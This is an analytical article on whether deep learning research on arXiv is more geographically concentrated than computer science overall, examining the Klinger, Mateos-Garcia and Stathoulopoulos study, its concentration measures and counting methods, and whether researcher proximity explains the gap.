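# The geographic concentration of deep learning research compared with computer science, and whether proximity explains it

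## What is being compared, and how concentration is measured

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, is more geographically concentrated than computer science as a whole, meaning that its leading countries and regions produce a larger share of its papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) found this pattern in papers on arXiv, an open online archive, in *Deep learning, deep change?*. They suggested that complex research may need people to work near each other.

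The claim compares deep learning papers with all computer science papers, including those on deep learning. The result depends heavily on how each paper is assigned a location and how concentration is measured.

### Deep learning inside computer science

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's output fits the data. In a deep network, the units sit in layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so later layers come to represent more abstract features of an image or sentence.

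Research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s, but deep networks became practical only when researchers had large labelled datasets from the web, powerful graphics processors and better algorithms. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed how well such a network could recognise images, and other researchers quickly adopted the method. In a revised version of *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) put deep learning at 3% of computer science papers on arXiv before 2012 and 15% afterwards.

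Deep learning spread unevenly across computer science. Authors who post a computer science paper on arXiv file it under one or more of about 40 categories, such as robotics or databases. *Is AI eating software?*, an earlier analysis by the same three researchers at Nesta, the British innovation foundation where they worked, found that the ten categories with the heaviest use of deep learning held a third of all the papers and 94.5% of the deep learning ones. Computer vision, sound and language were prominent among them. Comparing deep learning with computer science therefore partly means comparing vision and language research with logic, networking and other subjects, and any difference in where those subjects flourish will affect the result.

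Deep learning is also narrower than artificial intelligence, which includes logical reasoning, planning and other methods that need no neural network. In Nesta's analysis, arXiv's AI category was not among the heavy adopters of deep learning, and its papers leaned towards older symbolic and probabilistic approaches. The researchers identified deep learning papers by the words in their abstracts, not by category, so they could measure how far the method had spread within each category. Counts of AI papers cannot stand in for counts of deep learning papers. For instance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI at 40.9% of the computer science publications for 2024 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. That figure covers AI of every kind and comes from a different database, so it should not be read as a continuation of the earlier figures of 3% and 15%.

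### arXiv, and how a paper gets a location

The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991. Researchers post papers there for free as preprints, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. Moderators check that a submission suits its subject area and has some scholarly value, but do not review it as a journal would. The archive now holds more than three million papers in eight subject areas. Its computer science section received 136,823 articles in 2025, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*, plus 15,395 cross-lists, which are papers filed mainly under another subject. Klinger and colleagues had about 134,000 papers across all years.

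Analysts locate a paper by the institutions its authors list. They match each name to an entry in a directory of research organisations, take the coordinates from that entry, and find the country and region that contain them.

A publication's recorded affiliation can be wrong, and its country can be missing. Stanford HAI uses affiliations that OpenAlex sometimes infers from an author's most recent publications, and it still has no country for 39.3% of the AI publications of 2024. China has 17.8% of all the publications in that count, but about 29% of those with a known country.

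When a paper's authors work in several countries, whole counting (also called full counting) gives each country a full credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish four ways of dividing the credit and apply them to an imaginary paper with five authors. Two authors work at one organisation in Country 1 and list two addresses there between them. Two others share an address in Country 2. The fifth has two affiliations, one at another organisation in Country 2 and one in Country 3.

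| Counting rule | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fractional, equal weight per country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fractional, equal weight per organisation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fractional, equal weight per address | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fractional, equal weight per author | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| First author only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

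Country 3 contributed half of one author's affiliation. It gets anything from nothing to a full paper, depending on the rule.

Under whole counting, the credits also add up to more than the number of papers. Suppose four of ten papers are by Americans alone, two by French researchers alone and four by teams from both countries. The United States gets eight credits and France six, for a total of fourteen. The American share is then 57% of the credits, although 80% of the papers have an American author. If the countries on each paper instead split one credit equally, the United States gets six of ten credits, or 60%. All three percentages are correct, so a reader who sees only "the American share" cannot tell which one is meant.

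Waltman and van Eck recommend fractional counting when comparing citation scores between fields, because whole counting counts co-authored papers several times and so favours fields where co-authorship is common and goes along with extra citations. A similar worry applies to concentration. If deep learning papers have co-authors in different countries more or less often than other papers do, whole counting will affect the two fields differently, even if their research is distributed in the same way.

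### Top-k share, Herfindahl index and RCA

Once every paper has a location, each country has a share of the field, and the shares add up to 1. The shares, from largest to smallest, are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest:

Tₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Klinger and colleagues used the top 10 countries and the top 30 regions, and for these curves they kept only papers with more citations than the median for their year. The measure is easy to read, but it depends on the choice of k and does not change when papers shift between places within the leading group.

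The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, takes in every place at once. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here n is the number of places. Squaring gives the big producers extra weight. The index H is 1 if a single country produces everything and 1/n if all n countries produce the same amount. H is also the chance that two papers picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked, come from the same country.

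Relative comparative advantage, or RCA, describes one place and not the whole distribution. Let Dᵢ be the number of deep learning papers from place i and Cᵢ the number of all its papers, and let D and C be the world totals. Then

RCAᵢ = (Dᵢ / Cᵢ) ÷ (D / C)

The first bracket is deep learning's share of the place's own papers, and the second is its share of the world's papers. Rearranging gives (Dᵢ / D) ÷ (Cᵢ / C), the place's share of deep learning papers divided by its share of all papers. A ratio above 1 means the place specialises in deep learning. Economic geographers also call this ratio the location quotient.

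Klinger and colleagues warn that RCA is unreliable for small producers, so they included only the larger countries and regions. If deep learning makes up 15% of papers worldwide and a country has published four papers, its RCA is 0 with no deep learning papers, 1.7 with one, and 3.3 with two. One or two papers could therefore move the country from the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

A hypothetical world has three countries, which produce 50%, 30% and 20% of its computer science papers. In the first case below, their shares of deep learning papers are 60%, 30% and 10%. In the second case, the smallest producer specializes in deep learning.

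| | Computer science | Deep learning, case 1 | RCA, case 1 | Deep learning, case 2 | RCA, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Country B | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Country C | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Top-1 share | 50% | 60% | | 40% | |
| Herfindahl index | 0.38 | 0.46 | | 0.34 | |

In case 1, the Herfindahl index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 for computer science and 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 for deep learning. The top-1 share is 50% for computer science and 60% for deep learning. Deep learning is more concentrated on both measures because the country with the largest share of computer science is the one that specialises in deep learning.

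In Case 2, Country C has the highest RCA in the table, 1.5, but deep learning is less concentrated than computer science. Country C's share of computer science is small, so its specialisation in deep learning makes the shares more even. If a fraction e of the world's papers moves from a country with share a to a country with share b, the Herfindahl index changes by 2e(b − a + e). The index therefore falls whenever the receiving country's share after the move is smaller than the losing country's share before it. Here a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and e is 0.1, so the index falls by 0.04, from 0.38 to 0.34.

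So a map of high RCAs is not evidence of concentration by itself, because concentration also depends on how large the specialised places were to begin with. In the data of Klinger and colleagues, Singapore and Quebec both specialise in deep learning, but each produces far fewer papers than the United States. If their extra share came from the American share, the Herfindahl index would fall.

The two measures of concentration can also rank the two fields differently. If the deep learning shares were 45%, 45% and 10%, the top-1 share would be lower than in computer science (45% against 50%), but the Herfindahl index would be higher (0.415 against 0.38). The top-2 share would also be higher, at 90% against 80%. Whether deep learning counts as more concentrated would then depend on the measure, so it is useful to have more than one.

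### The level, the gap and the trend

People who discuss the geography of AI tend to run together three separate questions:

- How concentrated is deep learning research?
- Is it more concentrated than computer science?
- Is the difference between them growing?

A top-10 share of 60% would show that deep learning research is concentrated, but not whether it is more concentrated than computer science, which might have the same figure, or whether proximity explains the difference. Most research comes from a fairly small number of countries, and we should expect the same of deep learning, so the finding that needs explaining is the gap between the two fields.

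The gap can shrink while deep learning becomes more concentrated. Suppose the top-10 share rises from 60% to 66% in deep learning and from 54% to 62% in computer science. Deep learning has become more concentrated and still exceeds computer science, but the gap has narrowed from six points to four. Klinger and colleagues report that deep learning was more concentrated "at all points" between 2009 and 2017, which answers the second question for those years. They also report that concentration in deep learning fell around 2012 and then rose, but the whole arXiv collection showed a similar disruption, so the third question needs care.

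The third question is also complicated by deep learning being part of computer science. As deep learning makes up more of the field, the gap in concentration between the two shrinks, even if every country's share of deep learning papers and of other computer science papers stays the same. Suppose ten countries always produce 60% of deep learning papers and 50% of all other computer science papers. When deep learning is 3% of computer science, these countries produce 50.3% of all computer science papers, and the gap is 9.7 points. When deep learning reaches 15%, they produce 51.5%, and the gap is 8.5 points. At 40%, the gap would be 6 points. Comparing deep learning with the *rest* of computer science avoids the problem, since that gap stays at ten points.

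### Why countries and cities can give different answers

A country's share of papers is the sum of its cities' shares. Concentration does not add up so neatly. The Herfindahl index across cities is

H(cities) = s₁²h₁ + s₂²h₂ + … + sₙ²hₙ

where sᵢ is a country's share of the world's papers and hᵢ is the Herfindahl index among the cities inside that country. A field can therefore be concentrated across cities because a few countries dominate it, or because each country does its research in one place.

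In case 1, deep learning is more concentrated than computer science by country (0.46 against 0.38), but it could still be less concentrated by city. This would happen if each country divided its computer science equally between two cities, and Countries B and C did the same with deep learning, while Country A spread its deep learning equally over four. The largest city's share would then be 25% in computer science and 15% in deep learning, and the Herfindahl index across cities would be 0.19 and 0.14. Two fields can also have identical national shares but differ by city, if only one of them is concentrated in a single city per country.

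Testing whether proximity explains concentration requires knowing whether researchers share a building or a city, and data for a country the size of the United States or China are too coarse to show this. Regional data come closer, but regions can differ greatly in size. The boundaries that Klinger and colleagues used treat California as one region but split London into boroughs such as Camden. They note that London might otherwise have ranked high. Its research instead appears as several smaller centres a short train ride apart.

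## The arXiv study that found the gap

The comparison between deep learning and computer science was a side result of Klinger and colleagues' study of general purpose technologies. Such technologies, like the steam engine and electricity, improve quickly, spread to many sectors and prompt further inventions in them. Little research existed on where they develop, and deep learning was a recent case with good records. The comparison takes up only a few sentences of the paper, and the abstracts of its three versions (2018, 2019 and 2021) do not mention it.

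The researchers based their main expectation on studies of product life cycles. When a technology is new, nobody knows which design will become standard, so newcomers can compete and activity shifts between places. Once a standard design emerges, size becomes an advantage and activity settles in fewer places. If deep learning followed this pattern, its geography would be volatile at first and more concentrated later. To test this, the researchers needed a date and a location for every paper.

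### From preprints to places

The researchers began with more than 1.3 million arXiv papers and selected about 134,000 that had been filed under computer science or under stat.ML, the machine learning category of arXiv's statistics section. To find out where the papers' authors worked, they looked up each title in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of about 140 million academic papers and documents. The database had no approximate search, so they had to format the titles exactly as it did. They found a match for 90% of the papers. The 134,000 are probably the papers that were matched, because the study's descriptive table covers 131,189 papers, well over 90% of 134,000.

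Microsoft Academic Graph supplied each paper's institutions, citation count and publication date. The study therefore dates papers by when they were published, not when they were posted on arXiv. The team explored the data in July 2018 in a notebook called *Analysis for GPT paper*, where "GPT" stands for general purpose technology. One paper in the notebook reached arXiv in 2007 but counts towards 2003 because of this dating. The researchers also meant the match to filter out low-quality papers, since a paper in the database should have appeared in a journal or at a conference. The filter was not strict, though, as one of the few records printed in the notebook has "arXiv preprint" in the journal field.

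For the locations, the researchers used the Global Research Identifier Database (GRID), a directory of research organisations with their coordinates and alternative names. Where no name matched exactly, they compared spellings by two methods, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1, and combined the scores:

F = √((F₁² + F₂²) / 2)

They then took the entry with the highest F. They say the formula penalizes a match with one poor score, but it is more lenient than a plain average. For scores of 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.71, while the average is 0.5. In the data they released, Klinger and colleagues accepted scores from 0.85 to 1 and warned that any below 0.95 could be suspect.

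This left about 240,000 paper-institution pairs. The team assigned each pair to a country and a region by checking which boundaries on a public world map contained its coordinates. In the notebook, they counted pairs rather than papers, so a paper from two American universities and one French university counts twice for the United States and once for France. Whole counting by country would count it once for each.

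The researchers left out multinational companies because GRID can list several coordinates for one company, and they could not tell which office an author worked in. In the notebook, this step and a check for missing coordinates removed about 24,000 of 247,931 pairs. According to the 2019 version, the step excluded papers by researchers at multinational corporations, but the notebook removes only the company's own pair and still counts a university co-author. Either way, the loss matters because Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei are among the most active deep learning institutions in the collection.

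### Which papers count as deep learning

Klinger and colleagues used an algorithm to find the vocabulary, whereas an earlier study had searched for a fixed list of keywords. The algorithm, CorEx (Correlation Explanation), groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics. The researchers removed common and very rare words from the abstracts, dropped the shortest abstracts and settled on 28 topics. Two of these concerned deep learning, with terms such as "neural network" and "convolutional neural networks".

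Each word has a weight in each topic. A paper's score on a topic is the sum of the weights of the topic's words that appear in its abstract:

S = T₁δ₁ + T₂δ₂ + … + Tₙδₙ

Here Tᵢ is the weight of word i, and δᵢ is 1 if the abstract contains the word and 0 if it does not. The paper belongs to the topic if

S ≥ γ × Tmax

where Tmax is the topic's maximum weight and the researchers set γ at 0.5. Suppose the strongest word has a weight of 0.4, which makes the threshold 0.2. Two weaker words with weights of 0.12 and 0.10 would be enough together. If Tmax is the weight of the strongest word, as the notation suggests, that word would also be enough alone, even if the abstract mentions it only in passing.

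A paper counted as deep learning if it passed the threshold for either topic. The number of such papers is 15,062 in the text, about 11% of the total, but 15,602 in the descriptive table. The text probably has two digits swapped, and the table is probably right, because 15,602 and the table's 115,587 other papers add up to 131,189, the number of unique papers in the notebook. The 2021 version still has 15,062.

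Requiring both topics would have left only 1,604 papers. The researchers read samples from the two sets, judged them similarly relevant and kept the larger one. In the notebook, which used an earlier model with 39 topics and a lower threshold, they had kept only papers with both topics. They considered that set more accurate because the deep learning topics seemed to pick up more general machine learning. In that version, deep learning made up 0.7% of papers up to 2012 and 8.1% afterwards, compared with 3% and 15% in the published analysis. Deep learning came out more concentrated than computer science under both definitions, so the finding does not depend on the broader one.

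The deep learning papers in the published set are newer than the other papers, with an average publication year of about 2016 compared with late 2013, and they receive 6.2 citations a year compared with 2.5. They list only slightly more institutions, 1.75 on average compared with 1.71. The institution counts therefore do not suggest that deep learning needs unusually wide collaboration, but they would not capture a large team inside one laboratory.

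### Countries and regions

The United States produced about a third of both the deep learning papers and the other papers. China's share of the deep learning papers was more than double its share of the others, while France's share of the deep learning papers was smaller than its share of the others.

The American share of papers is about the same in both groups, so it does little to explain why deep learning is more concentrated. China clearly contributes to the difference. It was the second-largest producer of deep learning papers, and its share of them was more than twice its share of other papers. France, also among the ten largest producers, reduces the difference because its share of deep learning papers was smaller than its share of other papers.

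These are totals over all years, so they depend on when a country's research grew. Because deep learning papers are newer on average, any country that expanded its research late will have a larger share of them, even if it never favoured deep learning in any year. Yearly comparisons avoid this problem.

California had the largest share of any region, with 7% of all the arXiv papers. The rest of the top ten were Beijing, Massachusetts, New York, the south-west district of Singapore, Maryland, Ontario, Bavaria, Illinois and Texas. Bavaria was the only one in the European Union, which still included Britain at the time. Beijing, Singapore, Maryland and Quebec had substantially larger shares of deep learning papers than of other papers.

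### Specialisation before and after 2012

The researchers compared each place's relative comparative advantage (RCA) before and after 2012, using only papers with more citations than the median for their year.

China was the most specialised country, with an RCA after 2012 of about 1.7, the highest value on the researchers' world map. This may look low for a country whose deep learning share was more than double its share of other papers, but RCA divides by the share of *all* papers, including deep learning. If a country's share of deep learning is r times its share of other papers, and deep learning is a fraction p of the total, then

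RCA = r / (pr + 1 − p)

If r is 2 and p is 15%, the RCA is 1.74. The match is only rough because the first comparison covers all papers, while the second covers only the better-cited papers from after 2012.

China's RCA had hardly changed since 2012, and the researchers took this to mean that its strength in the field predated the boom. Yet in a later analysis of arXiv, Nesta found that China had trebled its share of AI research, a broader category, since 2012. These findings can both be true, because a country's RCA in a field stays the same if its share of all papers trebles along with its share of that field.

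Specialisation rose quickly in Singapore and South Korea, and also rose in Canada and the United States. Of the European countries among the 20 most active, only Britain and France gained, and France was still not very specialised. Klinger and colleagues interpreted these shifts as the early volatility they had expected.

Maryland, California and New York also became more specialised, but the biggest increase was in Oxfordshire, whose RCA grew more than sevenfold. No region in that chart is much above 2.25, so Oxfordshire must have started at about 0.3 or below. An RCA that low can come from a handful of papers, so chance may explain part of the increase.

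Later data from Nesta suggest that the rise in Oxford was more than noise. According to Research Professional News' *AI research in the UK becoming more concentrated* (2019), Nesta found that London, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Surrey produced 60% of British deep learning research in 2018, up 20 percentage points from 2010, and that Oxford's share increased dramatically. The report has no equivalent figure for British computer science, so it shows that deep learning became more concentrated within Britain, but not whether it was more concentrated than computer science.

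Klinger and colleagues also noticed that most of the top regions by number of deep learning papers had become more specialised since 2012. They suggested that large research centres have an advantage. That would help to explain the gap, because concentration rises when places that are already large specialise. But they picked the regions by their total deep learning output, most of which came after 2012, so regions that turned towards deep learning in those years were more likely to make the list. A fairer test would pick the regions by their size before 2012.

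The spread of RCAs across the 50 most active countries and 150 most active regions also narrowed between 2009 and 2017. The researchers took this as a sign that the field was settling down, but the spread could also have narrowed because the number of papers grew. There were few deep learning papers in the early years, so many places would have had very high or low RCAs by chance.

### The concentration curves

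Klinger and colleagues base their finding that deep learning is more concentrated on two charts. The charts show the shares of the top 10 countries and top 30 regions for each year from 2009 to 2017, for both deep learning and the whole collection. The researchers call the papers in these charts "highly cited", but the cutoff is the year's citation median, so about half of all papers qualify. In their test of whether deep learning had an impact on other fields, "highly cited" means the top quarter for the year.

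Judging by the charts' scales, both lines run between roughly 50% and 70% for countries and between roughly 30% and 70% for regions. The deep learning line is above the other in every year in both charts. In both fields, the leading places' share dropped suddenly around 2012 and then climbed again.

The charts understate the difference between deep learning and the rest of computer science, because the line for the whole collection includes deep learning. For a fixed group of ten countries, let D be their share of deep learning, R their share of the other papers and A their share of everything. If deep learning is a fraction p of the papers, then A = pD + (1 − p)R, and so

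D − R = (D − A) / (1 − p)

When p is 15%, a 10-point gap in the chart means an 11.8-point gap between deep learning and everything else. The citation filter probably raises p further, since deep learning papers get more citations and so pass it more often. If p were 25%, the same 10-point gap in the chart would mean a 13.3-point gap.

The fall and rise match the life-cycle pattern the researchers were looking for, and they concluded that the window for new entrants might be closing. But because the whole arXiv collection followed a similar path, Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that something else could explain it, such as the growing use of arXiv or open resources that let more places take part in research. The shared pattern is poor evidence for a life cycle in deep learning. It casts less doubt on the gap between the two fields, which existed before, during and after the dip.

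The notebook has exact percentages for deep learning, under its narrower definition and for all the years before and after 2012 together.

| Largest producers counted | Share of deep learning before 2012 | Share after 2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 country | 36.7% | 35.8% | −0.9 |
| Top 2 | 45.9% | 50.2% | +4.3 |
| Top 3 | 54.1% | 57.9% | +3.9 |
| Top 4 | 61.5% | 63.6% | +2.1 |
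| Top 5 | 68.6% | 68.9% | +0.4 |

The leading country's share fell slightly. The share of the second-largest producer, almost certainly China in the later period, rose from 9.2% to 14.4%, while the shares in third, fourth and fifth place all shrank. The combined share of the top two countries rose by more than four percentage points, but that of the top five barely changed, so whether concentration increased depends on how many countries are counted. The squared shares of the five largest countries, which make up most of the Herfindahl index, add up to 0.161 in both periods. The change therefore looks more like the emergence of a strong second country than a general consolidation.

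These percentages are hard to reconcile with the published chart. In the notebook, five countries account for almost 69% of deep learning research, while in the chart ten countries account for at most about 70%. The two use different definitions of deep learning, and may also differ in their citation filters and treatment of unlocated papers. The order of the two fields is the same in both, but the level of concentration could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

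In the notebook, the team also tried DBSCAN, an algorithm that ignores administrative borders and so would get around the problem of London's boroughs. It finds clusters wherever enough papers lie close together, by default at least 200 within 13 kilometres. The team applied it to three arXiv categories with a lot of deep learning (computer vision and two for machine learning) and to five with little, including logic and networking. After 2012, the number of clusters grew more in the first group, and clusters held a larger share of the research. The early clusters also covered less of the later work, which suggests that activity had moved to new places.

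The researchers wrote themselves a reminder to check whether rapid growth explained this. The concern is serious because, with a fixed minimum of 200 papers, a town that goes from 100 papers to 300 becomes a cluster even if its share of the field has not changed. The 2018 and 2019 versions of the paper do not include this check.

### The proximity explanation

In a single sentence, Klinger and colleagues suggest one "potential explanation" for the gap, which is that deep learning research "is more complex, requiring proximity for successful collaboration". In support, they cite the economic geographers Balland and Rigby, whose work on patent data has similar findings for complex technologies. They add that they would expect a general purpose technology to be concentrated because its developers and adopters need to coordinate.

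The study does not directly test whether proximity explains the gap. It measures neither how complex a paper is nor how far apart its authors work. The curves would look the same if deep learning clustered because a few universities could pay the highest salaries, or because a few governments spent heavily on it. The study's regression tests whether deep learning grows where related research and industry share a region, not whether researchers need to be near one another.

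The wording is firmer in the conclusion, where the researchers write that the higher concentration "suggests that DL researchers benefit from co-location" and supports the idea of local knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one group's research gives to others who did not pay for it. But concentration is what proximity was supposed to explain, so it cannot also be evidence that proximity matters unless other causes are ruled out.

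Elsewhere they are more careful, saying they cannot tell whether research and industry cluster together because of spillovers, a shared pool of skilled workers or access to finance. They concede that researchers pick up knowledge from far away, for instance at international conferences such as NeurIPS, and they planned to study co-authorship and citation networks to find out how much this happens.

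In the notebook, deep learning made up a larger share of the papers with both a Chinese and an American institution than of the collection as a whole, and these collaborations were becoming more important within deep learning. Although the collaborators are far apart, this is weak evidence against the proximity explanation. China specialises in deep learning, so we should expect papers with a Chinese institution to contain more of it wherever the co-authors are. Comparing the joint papers with China's other papers would be more informative.

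### What changed between the versions

Klinger and colleagues posted the first version in 2018 and presented a revised one in 2019 at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Both versions use the same arXiv data, describe the concentration curves in the same way and include the same sentence about proximity. For the 2019 version, the researchers added the footnotes on multinational companies and London's boroughs, and trained their industry classifier on about 200,000 company descriptions instead of 115,000. The regression results shifted slightly, but none of these changes affects the gap.

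The 2021 journal version still starts from about 134,000 papers, with the same match rate and the same two deep learning topics. It adds a second method, which identifies deep learning papers in Microsoft Academic Graph by that database's own subject keywords instead of using the topic model to label each paper. The abstract still includes China's rise and the finding of volatility followed by consolidation, but not the decline of several European countries.

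Klinger and colleagues also changed what they wrote about proximity in the abstract. In 2018 and 2019, they suggested that being close together may help people who develop the technology and people who apply it collaborate and learn from one another. In 2021, they dropped this suggestion and attributed strong deep learning clusters to the presence of related research and industry in a region, without saying how much of the benefit comes from people working near each other.

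## How far the counting method could produce the gap

The way Klinger and colleagues counted papers could account for part of the gap between deep learning and computer science. Some features of their method would make a small field look concentrated even if its researchers worked in the same places as other computer scientists. Other features would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Small numbers

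A small set of papers tends to look more concentrated than a large one, purely by chance. If 5,000 papers were distributed at random among 100 equally productive places, the places would average 50 papers each and the top ten would average about 62. The top ten would then hold 12 to 13% of the total, compared with 10% under an even split. With only 50 papers, about 60 places would have none, a handful would have two or three, and the top ten would hold about 40%.

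For the Herfindahl index, the size of this bias has an exact formula. If the true index is H and the sample has N papers, the index in the sample is on average

H + (1 − H) / N

The excess arises because two random picks from a sample of N papers have a 1/N chance of being the same paper, which always matches itself. If papers are spread equally across 100 places, the true index is 0.01. A sample of 5,000 papers gives about 0.010, but a sample of 50 gives about 0.030. Counting only pairs of different papers removes the bias.

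The top-k share has no such simple correction, and the problem remains when places have unequal shares. Suppose five countries hold 60% of a field between them and forty others hold 1% each, so the true top-10 share is 65%. In a sample of 60 papers, the top-10 share would average about 77%, because some of the small countries would be overrepresented by chance and fill the last five spots in the top ten. With 1,500 papers the average would be about 67%, and with 10,000 about 66%.

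Deep learning's share of the collection implies roughly 1,000 deep learning papers before 2012 and 14,600 afterwards. After the citation filter, the early years probably had one or two hundred papers each, while the later years had more than a thousand on average. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the gap in 2009, but very little of it in 2017. It might also explain some of the drop in concentration around 2012, since the bias shrinks as a field grows, but not the rise that followed, because the field was still growing. Chance affects the regional curves more than the national ones, since each region has fewer papers.

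The remedy is to compare deep learning with random samples of the same size. For each year, an analyst would take the computer science papers that passed the citation filter, draw as many at random as there are deep learning papers, and calculate the sample's top-10 share. A thousand such draws would show how much concentration to expect from a sample of that size. If the real deep learning share is higher than in nearly all the draws, chance does not explain it. Klinger and colleagues left small producers out of their comparisons of specialisation for a similar reason, but the 2019 version of their paper has no such test for the concentration curves.

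Economists ran into the same problem with factories. An industry with four plants will occupy at most four places, however its owners choose the sites. In 1997 Glenn Ellison and Edward Glaeser proposed a "dartboard" measure, which compares an industry's geography with what would happen if its plants landed on the map like darts, with larger places more likely to be hit. Let sᵢ be a place's share of the industry and xᵢ its share of all employment. Then

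G = (s₁ − x₁)² + (s₂ − x₂)² + …

γ = (G / (1 − X) − P) / (1 − P)

Here X is the sum of the squared xᵢ, and P is the Herfindahl index of plant sizes, which is large when a few plants dominate. If location is random, γ is zero on average. Ellison and Glaeser found that almost all American manufacturing industries were more concentrated than random location would predict, though about half were only slightly so.

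Here sᵢ is a place's share of deep learning papers and xᵢ is its share of computer science papers. Each paper counts as a plant of equal size, so P is 1/N. In the earlier three-country example, when the largest producer specialises in deep learning, G is 0.02 and 1 − X is 0.62. With 5,000 deep learning papers, γ is 0.032. With 20, it is −0.019, because 20 papers placed at random according to the computer science shares would usually differ more from those shares than the papers in the example do.

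The dartboard index measures any departure from the geography of computer science, whether towards more concentration or less. When the smallest producer specialises instead, deep learning is less concentrated than computer science, yet G and γ are exactly the same. Comparing same-size samples is therefore the better test of whether deep learning is more concentrated.

### Overlapping groups

The published curves usually understate the gap because they compare deep learning with all of computer science, including deep learning itself. If deep learning makes up a share w of all the papers, and the same ten countries lead in both groups, the measured gap is (1 − w) times the gap between deep learning and the rest of computer science.

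In Klinger and colleagues' data, w is 0.12, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.8 points. If w were 0.41, about the current share for all types of AI in OpenAlex, the same gap would appear as 5.9 points.

Overlap can also create a gap where none exists, if different countries lead in the two groups. Suppose Country A has 50% of deep learning and 30% of the rest of computer science, while Country B has 30% and 50%. Both groups are equally concentrated, with a top-1 share of 50%. But if deep learning makes up 15% of the combined total (w = 0.15), Country B leads that total with 47%, and deep learning appears to be 3 points more concentrated than computer science.

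The counting method probably has only a small effect here. Suppose deep learning and the rest of computer science are equally concentrated, but the ten leaders in the rest of computer science have a share of deep learning 10 percentage points lower than that of deep learning's own ten leaders. With w at 0.12, the false gap could be at most 1.2 percentage points.

### What arXiv covers

Computer scientists' use of arXiv varies widely by subject. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for 82,427 papers published by 63 selective conferences between 2007 and 2017, as listed in DBLP, an open bibliography of computer science. The proportion found rose from 1% for 2007 to 23% for 2017. It was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, and close to zero in some other areas. They accepted only identical titles, but a manual check suggested that they missed only about 6% of the papers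 that were on arXiv.

arXiv therefore gives a distorted picture of computer science as a whole. In 2017 the theory conference SODA accepted 182 papers and the robotics conference ICRA accepted 771, but Sutton and Gong found 103 of the first and 117 of the second on arXiv. Relative to robotics, theory has almost four times as much weight on arXiv as it has at the conferences. Klinger and colleagues also noticed that almost 20% of the collection carried the category code cs.IT. They took this for a catch-all called "Information Technology", but the code stands for information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data.

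If theory is spread over more countries than the rest of computer science, arXiv data make computer science look more dispersed than it is and exaggerate the gap. A wider spread is plausible because theory needs little equipment, but Sutton and Gong did not break their figures down by country.

 

Counting arXiv papers can create a false gap between fields if countries differ in how much of their work they post, and differ more in one field than in another. If every country posts 65% of its machine learning papers, each country's share of machine learning is the same on arXiv as it is overall, even if they post other subjects at a different rate. But suppose two groups of countries each produce half of all deep learning papers and half of all other papers, and both post 20% of their other papers. If the first group posts 60% of its deep learning papers and the second posts 30%, the first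 will have 67% of the deep learning papers on arXiv but 50% of the rest. The count would then show a gap of 17 points, even though the two groups produce equal numbers of papers in both categories.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Sutton and Gong argue that arXiv helps researchers in small groups and less developed countries get their work noticed, which gives them a stronger reason to post. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that countries and research communities may differ in how readily they use arXiv, and recommend checking the results against peer-reviewed papers and patents.

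Posting papers on arXiv also became more common during the years of the study. Sutton and Gong found a sharp increase from 2014 in computer vision and language research, two of the subjects that adopted deep learning most heavily. Some of deep learning's growth on arXiv must therefore come from researchers who began to post work they would previously have published elsewhere. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, linked arXiv authors to other publication records and found that about three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. A country can therefore seem to enter the field when its existing researchers have only started using arXiv.

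arXiv's recent rule changes can't affect curves that end in 2017, but they would complicate a repeat of the study:

- Since late 2025, the computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review.
- Since January 2026, as Li and colleagues describe, authors have needed both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the same domain for automatic endorsement. Anyone else needs a personal endorsement.
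- Since October 2026, each submitter has had a limit of two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit after monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363.

A newcomer can find an endorser more easily where many colleagues already post. The monthly limit applies to the person who submits, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Both rules could raise established centres' share. They may also affect AI more than other subjects, since submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

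### Missing companies and uneven regions

Leaving out multinational companies probably makes the gap look too small. Several of the companies most active in deep learning are American or Chinese, and these two countries already lead the field. Suppose the top ten countries hold 60% of deep learning papers and 55% of other papers without companies. If companies make up 10% of the final total in deep learning and 3% elsewhere, and 90% of their papers come from the top ten countries, the shares become 63% and 56%, and the gap grows from 5 points to 7.

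The effect on regions is harder to predict, because a company may have laboratories in many cities. Assigning all of Google's papers to California would have been worse than leaving them out, since it might have made research look more regionally concentrated than it is.

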